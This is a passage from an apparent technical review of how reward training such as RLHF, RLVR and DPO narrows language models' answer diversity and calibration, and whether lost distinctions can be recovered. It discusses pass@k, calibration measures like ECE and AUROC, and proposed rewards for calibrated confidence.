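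A result from Huang and colleagues fits this explanation. After they trained a model for 20 passes through a mathematics dataset without a KL penalty, it did well on similar problems, but its pass@k collapsed on a much harder set. Barzdukas and colleagues found strong interference between question sets, which also makes the explanation plausible. However, neither experiment traced individual solution methods.

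When pass@k falls, correct solutions have become rarer but may not have disappeared. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the model in the example would still solve 99% of the hard problems given 1,024 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues also used the same sampling settings as Karouzos and colleagues, and these settings can hide rare answers that a model still holds.

Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that RLVR models reason only in ways already available to the base model. Their evidence comes from open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained with the methods of early 2025. The loss of rare solutions doesn't depend on this claim, because training could teach a model new solutions to some problems and still make old solutions to others rarer.

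### Does sharpening depend on the pipeline?

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 and pass@k together. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way, and applied GRPO either directly to a checkpoint or after SFT. Applying GRPO directly to a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens raised its pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially.

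In the usual pipeline, SFT raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly while pass@1 kept rising. Bansal and colleagues therefore conclude that SFT, rather than reinforcement learning, limits exploration. They suggest that SFT has already shown the model solutions to the training questions, so reinforcement learning refines what the model already knows.

Their experiments with richer data complicate that conclusion. When SFT used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone solved more problems within 8 and 32 attempts than either direct reinforcement learning or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. SFT followed by reinforcement learning had the best pass@1. SFT had widened the range of problems the model could solve in several attempts, and the later reward training partly reversed that gain.

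SFT also can't be necessary for sharpening, because Yue and colleagues found it in mathematics models trained directly from base models. Those models were much stronger at the start. A weak checkpoint that solves 2% of problems has few correct solutions to lose and many to gain, so its pass@32 can rise even if some rare solutions become rarer. A strong base model may already be able to solve most of the problems, but not reliably, like the fine-tuned model in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The model's ability before reward training may therefore matter more than whether it went through SFT.

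In the other study, the crossover often came after more than 32 attempts, but Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. They also gave the base checkpoints eight worked examples in the prompt and the trained models none. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints did not improve at all, and the reported results exclude them. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning worked less well until they added more mathematics to the pretraining data.

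In the more recent runs by Yu and colleagues, the fall in pass@k is sometimes small or absent. The 3-billion-parameter base model solved 92.8% of MATH500 problems within 64 attempts, and four of its six trained versions solved slightly more. GRPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's figure from 94.8% to 93.0%, a difference of nine problems. GTPO caused the largest fall at both sizes and also kept the fewest strategies. Across algorithms, models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but these correlations are based on only six models of one size and five of the other.

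### Constant entropy with collapsing variety

In some image models, the usual entropy measure can't detect a loss of variety at all. A flow-matching model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over many steps. When developers train such a model with reinforcement learning, each step takes the form

$$x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t)+\sigma_t\sqrt{dt}\;\epsilon.$$

The network chooses the mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$, and the software adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ whose size a fixed schedule determines. The entropy of a Gaussian depends on its spread and not on its mean. For an image representation with $d$ dimensions, the entropy of each step is

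$$H_t=\frac d2\ln\!\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\,dt\big),$$

which contains nothing that training can change. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, point out that the entropy of the whole sequence of steps is constant too, because it is the sum of these terms and the entropy of the starting noise.

The finished images can still become more alike. Before training, two samples of starting noise might lead to a portrait of an old man outdoors and one of a young woman in a studio. Training can change the means so that both samples lead to the same studio portrait. Each path from starting noise to finished image contains as much noise as before, but the later steps bring the paths together.

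Tan and colleagues measured this in FLUX.dev, an image model they trained with a version of GRPO to score well on a model of human preferences. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. Training reduced the average distance between images, measured with the vision network DINO, from 0.70 to 0.54, and the effective number of distinct images per prompt from 5.14 to 2.82. Adding a bonus for ordinary entropy didn't help, as the effective number still fell to 2.74.

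The reward in this experiment could score some images higher than others, so not all of the lost variety is excess loss. The entropy of the finished images presumably fell, but nobody can calculate it directly for such a model. Researchers use the entropy of the steps instead, which is the measure the counterexample is about.

Average token entropy has a similar but less severe weakness in language models. Suppose a model recommends coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%, then explains its choice in about 50 tokens. The choice of drink contributes 0.67 nats to the entropy of the whole answer, or 0.013 nats per token. If token entropy averages 0.5 nats, always recommending coffee would lower it by less than 3%, and slightly more varied wording could offset that drop. Karouzos and colleagues found that wording became more varied as meaning narrowed. Liu measured a fall in token entropy during DPO,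 but this is also hard to interpret without knowing which tokens became more predictable.

### Comparing equally rewarded answers

To isolate excess loss, a researcher has to compare the distribution among equally rewarded answers before and after reward training. With a pass-or-fail reward, the comparison for correct answers is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{+}_{\text{after}}\,\|\,\pi^{+}_{\text{before}}\big),$$

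where $\pi^{+}$ is the policy's distribution over answers given that the answer is correct. This is the inside-class divergence introduced earlier, applied to the correct answers. Unlike entropy, it detects a reversed order, such as the change from 6:3:1 to 1:3:6.

Huang and colleagues show how to estimate changes of this kind from samples. For each correct answer, they take the logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, then subtract the average of these logarithms over all the correct answers in the group. The result is zero for every correct answer if training has multiplied their probabilities by the same factor. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.5$, the exact optimum multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 1.76. The collapsed policy with the same accuracy multiplies A's probability by 2.8 and cuts B's to about a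 quarter and C's to less than a fifth of their original values.

Sampling only from the trained model can miss what it has lost, because answers that training has made improbable seldom appear in the samples. It is safer to also collect correct answers from the model before training and check what probability the trained model assigns to them. The earlier model should be the checkpoint at which reward training began, and the comparison should use the same prompt format and unmodified probabilities for both models.

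Ordinary answers are harder to compare than the two numbers in the experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, because two long solutions can differ in wording, method or both. Yu and colleagues group solutions by strategy, which focuses the comparison on differences that matter to a mathematician. A checker that tests only the final answer puts sound and faulty reasoning in the same reward class, so some excess loss may be an improvement.

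A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same reward. A researcher can still measure how much the log-ratio of their probabilities changed, then subtract the reward gap divided by $\beta$, which is the change at the exact KL-penalised optimum. The remainder is a change that optimising the objective exactly would not produce.

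## Why do models lose calibration under reward training?

Models lose calibration because reward training encourages certainty even where pretraining would penalise it. If a pretrained model gives 90% probability to answers that are right only 70% of the time, its prediction loss is higher than if it gave them 70%. A reward for correct answers is highest when the model always gives its most probable answer, whether it had assigned that answer a probability of 55% or 95%.

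A base model can distinguish 55% confidence from 95% confidence, and a model may still hold this distinction when it is poorly calibrated. If it exaggerates all its confidences in the same way, it may still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and a simple rescaling can then correct the numbers.

### Why predicting text leads to calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a model that only learns to predict text should have meaningful confidence at all. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% on many questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability to 60% on all these questions, and raising the alternatives in proportion, would reduce the average prediction loss by

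$$0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023\text{ nats per question.}$$

Pretraining looks for exactly such reductions, so a well-trained model should have few of them left.

The probability of an answer is harder to define when a model replies freely, because it can word the same answer in different ways. Asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 replies, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 replies mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, the largest group is right for 70% of the questions with 70% confidence.

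They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction based on its confidence in its most probable answer would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds every correction that is easy for the network to learn. A correction should be easy if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely its reply is to mean Paris. Without that estimate, it can't determine which first words to make more or less likely. They prove only weaker statements for these last two steps.

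Their experiments support the argument. They ran more than 650 tests on base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The tests used two datasets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

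The base and SFT versions of Zephyr, the chat model in Liu's study of answer variety, were better calibrated than the DPO version. This fits the theory, because SFT, unlike DPO, uses the same kind of prediction loss as pretraining.

Step-by-step reasoning, as well as reward training, can make a model poorly calibrated. Base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned this way, since a model usually can't predict its final answer before doing the working. These base models were underconfident. For example, a model might reach the right answer in 60% of its attempts and spread the rest over many different wrong answers. Its most common answer is then almost always right, although its measured confidence is only 60%. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on the school-level problems of GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder ones.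 Reasoning can therefore explain some miscalibration, but not a general tendency towards overconfidence.

### What a correctness reward encourages

Consider 100 questions that a model can't tell apart. Answer A is right on 70 of them and answer B on the other 30. If the model gives A with probability $p$, its expected reward is $0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$, which keeps rising until the model always answers A.

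| Probability of A | Expected reward | Average prediction loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.696 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.70 | infinite |

The prediction loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, which is calibrated, but the reward is highest at 100%. Always answering A is sensible if the user wants a single answer, but the model's probabilities no longer show that A is wrong on 30 of the questions. The model would be just as certain on questions where A was right 55% or 95% of the time. Methods that estimate uncertainty by comparing sampled answers also fail, because all the samples agree.

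A KL penalty doesn't preserve the 70:30 split between A and B, because A earns more reward on average. The optimum exaggerates the split, just as it exaggerates a majority preference among annotators. Since the change is part of the optimum, it isn't excess loss.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that any policy that maximises correctness must put all its probability on one complete response. Their proof shows only that such a policy is one of the best, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. They explain more convincingly how overconfidence spreads. Training makes the model nearly certain of its answers to the training questions, and it remains nearly certain on similar questions where the same answer is wrong.

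Many models can also state a confidence, such as "I am 80% sure". *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correctness reward does not depend on this confidence. A right answer earns 1 whether the model says it is 60% or 100% sure, so the stated number is an ignored distinction in the strict sense. Training can therefore change the number as a side effect, for example because the ordinary gradient tends to reinforce whatever the model already says most often.

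Answering "I don't know" earns the same zero reward as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) compares two DeepSeek models on a set of factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had more reinforcement learning, left 81. But imitation can have the same effect. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning left 102 questions unanswered, compared with 1,136 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

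Learned reward models can penalise doubt directly. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, scored plain answers at 4.03, answers expressing certainty at 0.82, and answers expressing doubt at −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the plain and doubtful scores predicts that people would choose the plain answer 99.7% of the time.

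### Overconfidence that rescaling can repair

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration generally improved with model size.

They also tested a model trained with RLHF, which at first looked very badly calibrated. They then raised its temperature to 2.5, which divides the log-odds between any two options by 2.5. If the model had given one of two options 99%, its confidence fell to 86%. This same setting largely fixed calibration on three evaluations.

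The KL-penalised optimum helps explain why one temperature can work so well. Suppose the reference policy is calibrated and gives the better of two answers a probability of $p$. That answer earns $p$ on average and the other earns $1-p$, so the log-odds after exact training are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{2p-1}{\beta}.$$

Both terms grow with $p$, so the ranking of questions by confidence doesn't change. Except near certainty, the second term is also roughly proportional to the first, so dividing the sum by a constant almost restores the original log-odds. The table shows this for $\beta=0.1$.

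| Calibrated confidence | After reward training | After rescaling with a temperature of 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 55% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 70% |
| 95% | 99.9994% | 89% |

The trained policy is severely overconfident, but its probabilities still show which questions it was less sure about. With no penalty, all three confidences would become 100%, and adjusting the temperature could not separate them again. Kadavath and colleagues similarly warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature adjustment can't correct.

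### When lost calibration is lost information

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means the two differ by ten percentage points on average. ECE is a poor measure of discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

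A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, although its numbers are misleading.

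Rescaling can repair calibration only while the model still assigns different confidence values to different degrees of certainty. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time on half of its questions and 95% of the time on the other half. If its confidence differs between the two halves, it carries 0.12 nats of information about whether an answer is right, and the AUROC is 0.77. Changing the confidence values to 77% and 99.9994% leaves both figures the same. If the model becomes 100% confident on every question, the information falls to zero and the AUROC to 0.5.

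Information can also be lost when training distorts some confidences more than others. If the model's confidence rises from 60% to 99% on one question but only from 80% to 95% on another, the two end up in the wrong order, and no single temperature can correct it. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the effect of RLHF on calibration varies in this way. Its method predicts a separate temperature for each token from that token's features, and it improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods. This suggests that the model still held useful information about its uncertainty that the final probabilities alone did not contain.

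A model's stated confidence sometimes provides that information too. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), GPT-4's stated confidences were much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. Temperature can't correct every problem with stated confidence, though. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models still preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt at the highest temperature.

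### Calibration before and after training

The GPT-4 technical report documented the effect of RLHF on calibration, but few developers have reported it since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the reports for nine later model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none gave calibration results. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from smaller open models.

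*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. It also tested the instruction-tuned versions without the chat format, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt.

| ECE on MMLU | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
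|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training raised the expected calibration error by 0.13 and the chat format added another 0.03. In every family, the smaller model lost more calibration than the larger one. The instruction-tuned models had gone through several training stages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from reward training.

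The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Some of the overconfidence therefore depends on context, and presenting the answer as the user's reduces it without retraining.

Studies of RLVR isolate the effect of reward training better, because they test the same model before and after it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The other three studies in the table trained Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, on mathematics. All the figures use the confidence the model stated in its reply.

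| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other datasets | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 46% → 57% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues, other subjects | 45% → 44% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
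| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 44% → 71% | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.78 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on the kind of question used in training and rose on other kinds. The falls may reflect higher accuracy rather than better estimates by the models of their own reliability. If a model always reports 95% confidence, its ECE falls as its accuracy rises towards 95%. On other subjects, accuracy hardly changed, so growing overconfidence raised ECE.

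The model trained by Damani and colleagues is an extreme case. On HotpotQA it was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer would have the same scores, and rescaling could not recover any information from that constant confidence. However, the base model's stated confidence was already nearly uninformative. The probabilities of the trained model's answer tokens still had an AUROC of 0.72, so the model kept some ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones but didn't express it in its stated confidence.

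Ma and colleagues also measured confidence from token probabilities, and reported that overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, counting only the confidence ranges in which the model was overconfident. Over the same training, the ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. Under the paper's formula, the error in the overconfident ranges is part of the ordinary ECE and so can't exceed it. Since 0.362 is higher than 0.248, it is probably an average over the answers in those ranges alone. If so, the rise means that the overconfident answers became more overconfident on average, not that calibration as a whole got worse.

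AUROC based on token probabilities fell from 0.796 to 0.749 in the same experiment, which suggests a small loss of information that rescaling couldn't repair. But token probabilities are an imperfect measure of confidence. Fan and colleagues note that they reflect how likely the text is, so they can rise when a model becomes more confident in its wording but not in its answer.

Fan and colleagues used the same starting model and mathematics dataset as Ma and colleagues, but found a large improvement in discrimination. Their results varied considerably between training runs, so a single run is weak evidence either way. The evidence that RLVR makes models overconfident on unfamiliar subjects is stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse at ranking their answers.

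Writing confidence as a number also hides some information. Wang and colleagues found that three open models rarely stated a confidence below 50% even before RLVR. When Fan and colleagues averaged all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one it wrote, AUROC after GRPO rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on mathematics, while ECE hardly changed. The averaged confidence thus ranked the model's answers better than its written numbers did, but was still too high.

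### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed a way to make the reward depend on confidence. In their method, RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward works out to

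$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The model does best by stating $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The 70:30 questions are used again in the table.

| | Correctness reward | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A, states 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Always answers A, states 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
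| Answers A 70% and B 30% of the time, states the true chance of each | 0.58 | 0.37 |

RLCR gives the first two policies different rewards, so stated confidence now affects the reward. But it still favours always answering A. The model's uncertainty is preserved in the number it states but not in the variety of its answers, and a user who reads "70%" doesn't learn that the main alternative was B.

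The logarithmic score would not work for scoring forecasts here, because its penalty has no upper limit. A model can avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns a total reward of zero. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. This holds whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the Brier score, the honest answer in the 50% case earns 0.25 on average, while the deliberate error still earns zero.

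In experiments by Damani and colleagues, RLCR achieved an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.37 for ordinary RLVR. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with RLVR. Most of the improvement in ECE came from the reward, since giving the RLVR model the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34. On the six other datasets, RLCR's ECE was still 0.21, so the model's confidence remained unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

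Later studies disagree about the cost to accuracy:

- Ma and colleagues report an average of 56.5% for RLCR on mathematics and 60.4% for GRPO. But GRPO's score was 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, as it does under RLCR, so most of the gap may come from the prompt. On one of the five tests, AIME 2024, RLCR was still about 7 points behind with the same kind of prompt.
- Fan and colleagues found that RLCR scored 2 to 3 points lower than GRPO on mathematics and code.
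- Wang and colleagues found no cost. RLCR scored 65.3% on mathematics and RLVR scored 64.2%.

Ma and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and calibration is fundamental. If confident responses are more often right, then training that favours right responses also makes confident ones more common, which worsens calibration in an overconfident model. However, their derivation holds accuracy fixed when calculating the effect on calibration. Training on correctness also raises accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. In their setting, when calibration error depends only on the gap between average confidence and accuracy, accuracy always rises at least as much as average confidence, so the conflict disappears. Any trade-off in practice must then come from something else, such as noisier updates.

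DCPO rewards answer tokens for correctness and, separately, confidence tokens for calibration. In its developers' tests, it matched GRPO's accuracy and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13. Fan and colleagues also found good accuracy, but in their mathematics runs DCPO's ECE was 0.22, slightly worse than the 0.20 of GRPO, which had no calibration reward.

Calibration rewards face the same obstacle as rewards for rare correct answers, because a model that almost never gives its confidence as 40% hardly learns when it should. Wang and colleagues saw this effect in a model trained with RLCR. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

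They addressed this by fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning on examples with evenly spread confidence values. This lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy on both. Fan and colleagues replaced written numbers with the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which training can adjust directly. On mathematics and code, their method was more accurate and better calibrated than GRPO, RLCR and DCPO, which is further evidence that better calibration need not reduce accuracy.

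## Are the lost distinctions erased or only hidden?

Reward training hides many distinctions without erasing them. A model that gives one stock answer to an ordinary request will often give many others when the request changes, so the alternatives must still be in its weights. There is much less evidence that the model still holds information about how often the base model gave each answer.

### Three depths of loss

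A distinction can be missing from a model's samples, its output probabilities, or its weights and internal activations (the numbers the network computes while producing an answer). It is erased in the strict sense only if it is missing from the weights and activations.

A base model might suggest coffee and tea in a 60:40 ratio. If the tuned model gives tea a probability of 3%, ten samples will probably all be coffee, and sampling settings that drop the least likely tokens may rule tea out altogether, but tea will still be visible to anyone who can read the probabilities. If training lowers tea's probability to one in a billion, tea is for practical purposes absent from the output probabilities too. Even then, the network may still compute something that separates the two drinks, or suggest tea in response to another prompt. Strict erasure would mean that a base model with a 60:40 ratio and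 one with a 40:60 ratio become the same network after training, so that no analysis of that network could reveal which ratio it started from.

Failure to recover a distinction doesn't prove erasure, because a better method might succeed. Success can mislead too, if the method brings the distinction in from outside. Write $D$ for the base model's distinctions, $\theta$ for the tuned weights, and $E$ for anything else the method uses, such as labelled examples. If the recovered result $X$ depends on $D$ only through these two, the data-processing inequality gives

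$$I(D;X)\le I(D;\theta,E)=I(D;E)+I(D;\theta\mid E).$$

The term $I(D;\theta\mid E)$ is the information about $D$ that the tuned weights $\theta$ add to $E$, which is what the recovery method itself supplies. A recovery proves that the tuned model retained information about $D$ only if $E$ alone could not have produced the result.

### Which changes can be undone?

Suppose training raises each answer's probability to the same power, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to three correct answers.

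| | A | B | C | Expected Cs in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100 |
| Third power | 88.5% | 11.1% | 0.41% | 4 |
| Tenth power | 99.90% | 0.10% | 0.0000017% | 0.00002 |

With exact probabilities, anyone who knows the power can reverse either change. Raising the probabilities to the tenth power makes A 1,024 times as likely as B, and B 59,049 times as likely as C. The tenth roots of these numbers are 2 and 3, which are the ratios in the original 6:3:1. Typicality bias sharpens the distribution over equally useful answers in this way, and for one-token answers a higher sampling temperature undoes the sharpening.

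Samples give much less information. When the probabilities are raised to the third power, 1,000 samples contain about four Cs, give or take two. Taking cube roots puts C's original probability at 13% to 19% of A's, close to the true 17%. After the tenth power, the samples almost certainly contain no Cs, which shows only that C's current probability is probably below 0.3%. Taking tenth roots then gives a range of zero to 56% of A's for C's original probability.

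Some changes can't be undone even with exact probabilities. Raising the original probabilities to a single power can't turn the 6:3:1 split among correct answers into the collapsed policy's 95:4:1, because the ratio of A to B grew twelvefold while the ratio of B to C rose only from 3 to 4. If chance in the sampled responses produced that split, many different starting ratios could have led to the same result. To recover the original ratios, a user would need other evidence of them, either elsewhere in the network or outside it.

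### Asking a model for its distribution

Verbalised sampling is a way to look for traces of the lost distinctions by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues replace a request such as "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. They argue that training has narrowed the model's answers to the ordinary request, but that its most likely answer to a request for a distribution resembles what it learned in pretraining. The method adds no labels or training, so any alternatives it produces must already be in the tuned weights.

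They tested it on successive stages of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The base model scored 22.5 on a measure of variety based on the distance between embeddings. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 5.3 after DPO, while with verbalised sampling it stayed at about 15 throughout post-training. From these scores, the paper claims that the method recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity, but that figure includes the 5.3 points that were never lost. Of the 17.2 points that were lost, the method recovered about 9.7, or 56%.

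A score of this kind can't show whether the model has returned to its old proportions. Five very different jokes score well even if the base model would almost never have told four of them. In the paper's dice experiment, the average KL divergence from a fair die across the models tested fell from 0.926 with direct prompts to 0.027 with verbalised sampling. But a model could match a fair die by drawing on the common knowledge that each face is equally likely. West and Potts found that base models also have favourite numbers, so matching the die may take a model further from its base version's frequencies.

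In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet named California in 95 of 100 replies to "Name a US state", and only two states appeared in total. With verbalised sampling, 20 states appeared, and California came up five times. These prompts asked for 20 answers at a time, so the 100 answers presumably came from five lists. If no list repeated a state, the model gave the same 20 states in all five lists.

Only one experiment in the paper deals directly with frequency. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet for every possible answer to the same question, with a probability for each, and compared the probabilities with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents.

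| KL divergence from web frequencies | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated direct answers | 0.542 | 0.759 |
| A plain list of all 50 states | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.139 | 0.150 |

The plain list names each state once, which amounts to equal probabilities, so it scores the same for both models. The stated probabilities are much closer to the web frequencies, so they contain information about relative frequency. Someone could use them with a random number generator to draw samples in those proportions. But how often web pages mention Texas is not the same as how often a base model would answer "Texas", and a model could produce sensible numbers from what it has learned about population and fame. Zhang and colleagues call this a toy task, and *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that they mainly evaluated variety and left the comparison of probabilities with corpus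 frequencies to an appendix.

Asking for a list of answers adds more variety than asking for their probabilities. In the creative writing tests, asking for a list of five without probabilities gave between 59% and 89% of the improvement from verbalised sampling. On open-ended questions, the models produced 10% of the valid answers with direct prompts, 64% with a list and 67% with stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports mixed results from adding probabilities to a request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage rose from 92% to 94% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fell from 93% to 87% for GPT-4o.

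Other studies that ask models to state a distribution also support the division between what a model can describe and what it does. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to the distribution of human responses when they described it in one reply than when researchers sampled their answers repeatedly. Centaur-70B, a model built to simulate human behaviour, showed the opposite pattern, ranking second when sampled and last when asked for a description. Even a good description of human responses may differ from the responses the base model would have given.

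Stated distributions also vary too much between models to be just a record of the training text. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely travellers with various profiles were to fly to each of 300 US airports. Each model's top destinations stabilised after a few repetitions. But the distributions differed more between Llama models of different sizes than between prompts with different travellers or settings. Llama models of different sizes had the same five most likely destinations in less than 13% of cases. Models from one family were presumably trained on much the same text, so at most one of these distributions can closely match the frequencies in that text. The study did not compare the stated distributions with those of the base models.

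A decisive test would compare the base model's probability for each answer to a prompt with the probability the tuned model writes out for that answer. This comparison would need care, because the wording of a prompt can make even a base model's answers more alike.

### One answer in place of many

Variety across a model's answers can also move into each single answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that one reply from an aligned model covers most of the useful content that a base model spreads over several. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 questions about disputed matters and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. On the disputed questions, average reply length rose from 37 to 412, and replies to the same question had more words in common.

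To find out what was missing, they drew five base-model replies for each chat reply and had GPT-4 rate how fully the chat reply covered each one. Base-model replies with content that the chat model left out tended to get low helpfulness ratings. GPT-4 also sorted the replies by the position they took. On disputed questions, most of the base model's replies were a plain yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often and was more consistent across samples.

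Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift between two kinds of pluralism. A model has distributional pluralism if its repeated answers reflect the spread of views, and Overton pluralism if a single answer sets out the range of reasonable ones. The positions and the main arguments for them survive the shift, but the relative frequency of each position is lost. If one base model answers yes 60% of the time and another 95%, and both become chat models that always present both sides, a reader can't tell them apart. A reply could preserve the proportions by stating them, such as by saying that most historians favour one date, but coverage ratings don't test for this. Differences in voice also disappear when a single even-toned reply reports what an enthusiast and a sceptic would each have written.

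The method is also unlikely to detect the loss of rare views. A position that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 77% chance of being absent from five samples, and the sampling temperature of 0.5 probably made rare positions even rarer. The two sets of questions don't include tasks such as simulating a population, where the goal is to get the proportions right.

More recent evidence suggests that some differences between answers remain. Karouzos and colleagues tested whether answers implied or contradicted one another, and found that the Think version of Olmo 3 still gave contradictory answers to questions from PRISM, even though its phrasing had converged. They could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or just inconsistency.

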